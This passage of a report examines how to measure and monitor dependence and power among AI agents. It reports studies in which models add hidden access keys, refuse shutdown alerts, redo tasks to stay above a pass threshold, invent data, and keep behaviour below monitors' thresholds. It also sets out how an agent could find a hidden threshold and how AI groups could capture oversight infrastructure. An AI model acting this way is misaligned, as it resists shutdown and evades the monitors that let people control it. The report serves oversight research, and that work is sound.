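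Finding out who owns an agent is easiest inside one company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this setting with markets where several organisations accept common rules and with the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A market operator can require participants to declare their agents, but nobody can require this of everyone on the open internet. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that checks that each account belongs to a different human do not transfer to agents, which an operator can copy at almost no cost. No current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct.

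Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so outsiders could trace the action to the human owners. They also expect each A-corp to come to behave like a single agent, because the AI systems in charge could lose its money and computing power if they shared control with systems that had different goals. This is an untested prediction about incentives. Even if it is wrong, the certificates would help a monitor that could also see when one person owned several A-corps.

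### Would the agent use its position?

A dependence map describes an agent's position but not its inclination to seek or use power, which takes a different kind of test to measure. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer in an isolated test environment and looked for attempts to gain resources, avoid oversight or resist shutdown beyond what the task required. For example, a model might set up secure logins as instructed but also add a key that would let it back in later.

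Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation. The researchers varied whether they threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and whether they warned it that they would look for shortcuts. Each of the seven models did ten runs in each of the four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged all the results, including its own.

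The judge flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. After correction, rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The termination threat alone did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1% of tasks in that condition and about 2% in each of the others. The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer.

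Some of the flagged behaviour was probably not an attempt to gain power. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started the next task on the list before anyone had assigned it, which the researchers attribute partly to hallucination. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes returned to failed tasks to stay above the 70% threshold, and openly said so.

The test could also have missed cases. The judge flagged every run in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, but these cases were easy to spot. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks and assumed that the rest were harmless. If one in 100 of the unflagged tasks was a missed case, there would be about 27 more cases in addition to the 40 confirmed ones.

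The low rates also depend on what counts as power-seeking. During some tasks, the researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon the task, with a code from its original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately as resistance to goal modification, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Claude objected that the alert had arrived as a user message and might be fake. That caution is reasonable for an administrator, but the people in charge still couldn't stop the task.

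### Four combinations

The seven models all had the same position in this test, and nobody else depended on them. Their different rates therefore reflect the models rather than their place in a network. Combining such a test with a dependence map gives four cases:

| | Low inclination to seek power | High inclination to seek power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few agents need it | Ordinary checks | Remove it or cut its access, which costs the others little |
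| Many agents need it | Arrange a backup and protect the controls | Restrict it immediately and move the others to alternatives |

If many agents need M but it shows no sign of seeking power, treating it as a hostile agent would be a false alarm. The company should still act, because an outage could stop all purchases and a thief could take over M's position. A dependence map would miss an agent that few others need but that keeps trying to gain access. Such an agent is a real concern because it may be able to do harm with the access it already has, or make others depend on it later.

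Position and inclination may also affect each other. In the delegation experiment described earlier, both models were more likely to start exploiting delegates when they led larger groups. A model that behaves well as an unimportant assistant could behave differently once many agents depend on it, so the company should test M in a simulation of the position it will hold.

Even a low rate of power-seeking can matter when a model handles many tasks. If M sought power in 1% of its tasks and handled 1,000 tasks a day, the company would face about ten incidents daily. Azarm and colleagues also warn that replacing one model with another changes the risks. An update to the model behind M could suddenly make it more inclined to seek power without changing any arrow on the map.

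## How could a monitor use dependence measures, and what would it do with a warning?

The most complete plan for monitoring dependence among AI agents comes from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The paper starts from the idea that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do, could emerge from many narrower agents that use each other's skills rather than from a single model. In its example, one agent splits up the work on a financial report, and others find the company filings, extract the figures and analyse them. Together they can do a task that none of them can do alone, and developers who tested each agent separately would miss this ability.

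One proposal is for AI agents to trade in controlled markets, with only monitored channels to the outside world. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its actions. A monitor would use these records to track transactions, dependencies and information flows as they happen. It would look for agents critical to the market, power concentrating in a few hands, and ways agents might collude.

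The monitor would also search the interaction graph, a map of which agents deal with each other, for groups that are turning into a stable core. One measure of stability is the number of agents that belong to the core in both of two successive weeks, divided by the number that belong to it in either week. If the purchasing team's core is P, S1, S2 and M in one week and P, S1, S3 and M in the next, the result is 3/5, or 0.6. But if S3 is a new copy of S2, the group hasn't really changed and the result should be 1. Tomašev and colleagues note that copying and deleting agents makes tracking groups harder than in human networks.

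A stable core mainly shows activity, so it could leave out an agent that renews everyone's passwords once a month, even though they all need that agent. Looking for cores is better suited to noticing when a group gains new abilities, which is mostly what Tomašev and colleagues want to do.

To find powerful agents, Tomašev and colleagues suggest building on methods for identifying power in social networks, and cite a 1983 study by the management researcher Charles Fombrun. *Attributions of Power across a Social Network* is about whom people regard as powerful, the kind of reputation that Emerson wanted researchers to check against actual relations. Asking agents which others they have to give way to could help map believed dependence, but they might not mention M at all, because it has never made a demand. Tomašev and colleagues do say that a monitor would also have to consider each agent's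 tools, resources and possible actions.

Their paper contains no experiments. It doesn't show that a monitor could spot a core before it became dangerous, or that any score would pick out the agents able to force concessions. The authors acknowledge that many of their measures still have to be developed in practice.

### A monitoring cycle

A company could combine the measures described so far into a cycle and repeat it, for example, every three months:

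1. List the goals whose failure would cause serious harm, such as paying staff and suppliers. People have to choose these goals, and should include those of outsiders who could be hurt.
2. For each goal, map who or what can serve it. The map should include language models, passwords and employees as well as agents, and record how long each alternative would take to start working.
3. Remove agents from a copy of the system, both singly and in groups that might fail together, and measure the losses.
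4. Compare the results with those from earlier cycles.
5. If dependence on an agent has grown, find out why, who controls the agent and whether it could refuse to do its job.
6. Respond, then repeat the removal test to see whether the response worked.

The trend can reveal a problem that the map doesn't. In the earlier removal test, P lost 9 a day without M until an employee started paying by hand, and 2 a day after that. Suppose that in January the employee can take over after three days. By December, the only person who knew the supplier accounts has left, and it would take 15 days:

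| | January | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that need M | 4 | 4 |
| P's loss on the first day without M | 9 | 9 |
| Days until an employee can pay | 3 | 15 |
| P's loss over 30 days without M | 81 | 165 |

The number of arrows to M and the result of a one-day removal test haven't changed. But the loss over a month has doubled because a person left, and no agent caused it.

Investigating a warning before acting on it matters because most warnings could be false. Suppose a market has 10,000 agents, and ten of them are gaining power that they would misuse. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 109 warnings, of which only about one in twelve would be correct. If it froze every agent it flagged, it would interrupt about 100 harmless agents, including some that many other agents need.

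A monitor would do better to start with steps that take little effort, such as repeating the test or asking the owner for an explanation. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading on stock exchanges. A monitor could raise the cost of transactions for certain agents or limit how often they act, and in an emergency it could pause all non-essential activity. Normal trading would resume once investigators had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

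### What the monitor can see

How much of this cycle is possible depends on where the agents work. Reid and colleagues, who wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government, compare three settings:

| Setting | What a monitor can see | What it can test | Who can respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company | All the agents' logs, messages and permissions | A copy of the whole system | The company |
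| Shared platform | Activity on the platform, and what members agree to disclose | The agents of members that take part in joint tests | The platform and its members |
| Open internet | Its own agents, public records and voluntary reports | Its own agents, with simulated partners | Nobody with authority over the whole network |

Of the possible monitors, a company can do the most. Reid and colleagues recommend making some agents unavailable, delaying answers and corrupting intermediate results, then checking whether the system recovers. This is close to a removal test, although they propose it as a test of reliability. The companies they consulted had rarely connected agents to each other on purpose by mid-2026, so many companies' first dependence maps would mostly show agents that depend on tools and models. This early stage is a good time to start because the company can record what people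 can still do without the agents.

On a shared platform, each member can monitor its own agents but can't see the wider pattern. Suppose 50 companies each have one agent that relies on the same outside supplier. Each company sees a single dependence, unimportant on its own, and only someone who combines the companies' dependence maps would see all 50. The platform can require members to share their maps, but they may not want competitors to know who supplies them. They could instead report their suppliers to a neutral body that publishes only the totals.

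Reid and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to detect when a few agents on the open internet are gaining a disproportionate share of capabilities. No operator mediates between the agents there, so nobody can collect the data. Companies could volunteer to pool what they know, but methods for doing this are at an early stage. An agent trying to gain power would also have good reason not to volunteer. The DeepMind proposal fits a shared platform much better than the open internet, because it assumes that someone can require agents to identify themselves and keep logs.

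### Scoring groups instead of agents

Much of the power that people and organisations have over AI wouldn't appear in the records of an agent market. A technology company might influence a law, for example, without using an agent. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index covers this kind of power. It would compare groups that shape AI or are affected by it, starting with academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments.

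For each pair of groups, the index would describe one group's resources, how it can use them, and which of the other group's actions it can influence. It would also estimate how much the first group can change the probability of each action, and what each side would give up as a result. If a government can raise the probability that AI companies publish their safety tests from 0.3 to 0.8, that change of 0.5 is part of its power over them. The index would come closer to measuring power over others than a dependence map does, because it covers changes in what the other group does.

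Such changes are hard to measure because someone has to estimate what the companies would have done otherwise. The index has no scores yet. Its designers recommend that a varied group of experts decide its content through repeated rounds of anonymous surveys and interviews. The index wouldn't detect that a purchasing team had become dependent on M, or that one technology company had gained power over all the others, unless the experts divided the technology sector into smaller groups.

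Some disparities are desirable, so the designers don't want to reduce them all to zero. Governments, for example, should arguably have more power to make rules than companies. Some dependence among agents is also desirable, because a company that eliminated it would have to give every agent a payment credential, which would make theft much easier.

### When agents learn the rule

Once a monitor acts on a measure, agents and their owners have a reason to change the measure's value without changing what it is supposed to track. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable when people turn it into a target.

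Suppose a platform investigates every agent that more than 20 others depend on. An owner whose search agent has 60 dependent customers could avoid investigation by replacing it with three copies that have 20 each. The map would then show three modest-sized suppliers, although all 60 customers would still depend on the same owner. The measure can also be distorted without any scheming by the agent. For example, a developer might lower M's score by registering a backup that nobody has tried to use.

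Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out transactions to avoid a circuit breaker. They conclude that the monitor should use hidden metrics and keep changing them, as financial auditors do. Reid and colleagues likewise say that agents must not know what triggers an automatic limit on the use of shared resources.

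An agent can find a hidden threshold if the threshold stays fixed and the agent can see whether it has triggered a response. For a whole number from 1 to 1,000, this takes at most ten attempts, halving the range each time. Changing the threshold makes this much harder. For example, the monitor could pick a new number from 11 to 30 at random each week and investigate agents with at least that many dependents. An agent with 20 dependents would then face an investigation in about half of all weeks, and could eliminate the risk only by staying at ten or fewer.

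But secrecy makes the monitor less accountable, a drawback that Tomašev and colleagues don't weigh. An owner whose agent has been slowed down can't check whether the monitor applied its rule correctly or singled the agent out. Honest owners can't check in advance whether they comply. Outside researchers can't test whether the metric really finds powerful agents, and a monitor that favoured one company could use secrecy to hide the favouritism.

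As a compromise, a monitor could publish what it considers excessive dependence, the penalties and how to appeal, but keep the timing of removal tests secret. Auditing works in a similar way, since companies know the accounting rules but not which invoices an auditor will check. Owners would get the evidence after any action against them, and an independent reviewer could see everything. The public rule would have to count agents with a common owner together, because otherwise owners could still evade it by splitting an agent into several.

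Unannounced removal tests are also harder to manipulate than counts of arrows. If P can still buy supplies during a surprise outage of M, P has a real alternative, whether or not the register of backups lists one.

Reid and colleagues advise developers not to reward agents based on scores from safety monitors, because this could teach the agents to evade the monitors. For example, if M's developers rewarded it for a low dependence score, M might learn to hide that others depend on it.

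### Matching the response to the cause

The right response depends on why the dependence is a problem:

| Cause | Possible response | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is only one supplier | Add another | Both rely on the same model or credential |
| People can no longer do the work | Keep some of it for them and practise taking over | They can't handle the full volume |
| An agent has access it doesn't need | Remove the access | It has already copied the data |
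| An agent is accumulating resources | Tax or cap them | Its customers bear the cost |
| Others don't know about their alternatives | Tell them | They don't trust the alternatives |

Adding a supplier is one of Emerson's balancing operations, which he called extending the network. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models to reduce shared errors, but they also describe a case in which this didn't help. In 2025, agents from several companies were organising an event together in a public experiment called AI Village. OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real. To be independent, suppliers may therefore need separate sources of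 information as well as separate models.

Cutting access is the best response to threats that a removal test misses. If S1 could damage the supplier records, taking away its permission to edit them would protect P, but adding a third search agent wouldn't. P loses nothing from this change if S1 only needs to read the records.

Taxes work only if buyers can switch to another provider. Suppose a large payment provider charges 3 per purchase and a small one charges 4. A tax of 2 on the large provider raises its price to 5 if it passes on the whole amount, so customers have a reason to switch, and the small provider is more likely to survive. But if there is no other provider and P would lose 9 without payments, P will pay 5 instead of 3. The tax then makes P worse off and leaves it just as dependent, unless the money helps to pay for a second provider.

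A cap has a similar problem. If a platform limits each provider to half of the market and there is only one provider, half of the customers get no service. So the platform should help alternatives develop before it enforces a cap.

A monitor also has to decide what to tax or cap, since nobody can measure an agent's power directly. Tomašev and colleagues list taxes on excessive or dangerous accumulation of computing power and other forms of power. Reid and colleagues consider such corrections most practical for things a platform already tracks, such as reputation scores. This favours resources that are easy to count, but an agent with little computing power could still control the only payment credential.

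### The right to switch it off

A company usually has the legal right to switch off its own agents, but doing so can cause large losses. If the company loses 9 units a day without agent M and needs 21 days to replace it, it loses 189 units by switching M off. If a tested backup can take over after one day, it loses 9.

Suppose the firm that supplies M demands an extra 100. The company would be better off paying in the first case and refusing in the second, even though it has the same right to switch M off in both. The same calculation applies if M starts making mistakes. Without a backup, the company might tolerate up to 189 worth of errors before switching M off.

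Looking at society as a whole, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, who may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A monitor should therefore check whether these would work in practice. A government agency that could replace an AI system within a week depends on it far less than one that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the job.

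A human fallback must also be able to handle the volume of work. Suppose agents pay 1,000 invoices a day, while the remaining staff can pay 200. If the company switches the agents off, 800 invoices go unpaid every day. An exercise in which staff pay five invoices would show that they know the procedure, but not that they can handle the full workload. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a proportion of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. Keeping 5% of the invoices for staff might do that, but the company would still need a plan for finding more people and deciding which payments come first.

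Switching off one agent may not stop its work, because other agents it has delegated tasks to can keep running. Reid and colleagues suggest passing the shutdown signal to all these agents, and giving agents a time limit in case the signal doesn't reach them.

### A monitor that everyone needs

A central monitor can create the problem it is supposed to detect. Suppose a platform introduces a registry, R, that must approve every agent before it can trade. P's requirement for completing an order then becomes

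$$R \wedge M \wedge (S1 \vee S2).$$

Every agent on the platform now needs R, which can refuse any of them. R also holds a map of which agents depend on which others, which would show an attacker where to get the most leverage.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as a weapon. They call for several independent bodies that can monitor and intervene, but leave open how to keep those bodies accountable and incorruptible.

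One partial solution is to require agreement before anyone can freeze an agent. If one monitor can act alone and has a 10% chance of being captured, there is a 10% chance that someone can misuse its power. With three monitors, of which two must agree, the chance that at least two are captured is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. A single captured monitor could neither freeze an agent alone nor stop the other two from doing so. The coalition metrics proposed at RAND could be used to check whether people still hold enough of these votes. But the calculation assumes that the monitors are independent. If all three run on the same model, one attack might capture them all.

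The platform should also run removal tests on the monitor, R. If all trade stops when R goes offline, R can shut down the whole market. If trade continues as normal, anyone who can knock R offline can escape supervision. The platform could allow small, reversible transactions between agents that R has already approved, and hold larger ones until R or a substitute is working again. It would have to decide how long the market could run this way, and test whether the substitute can take over in that time.
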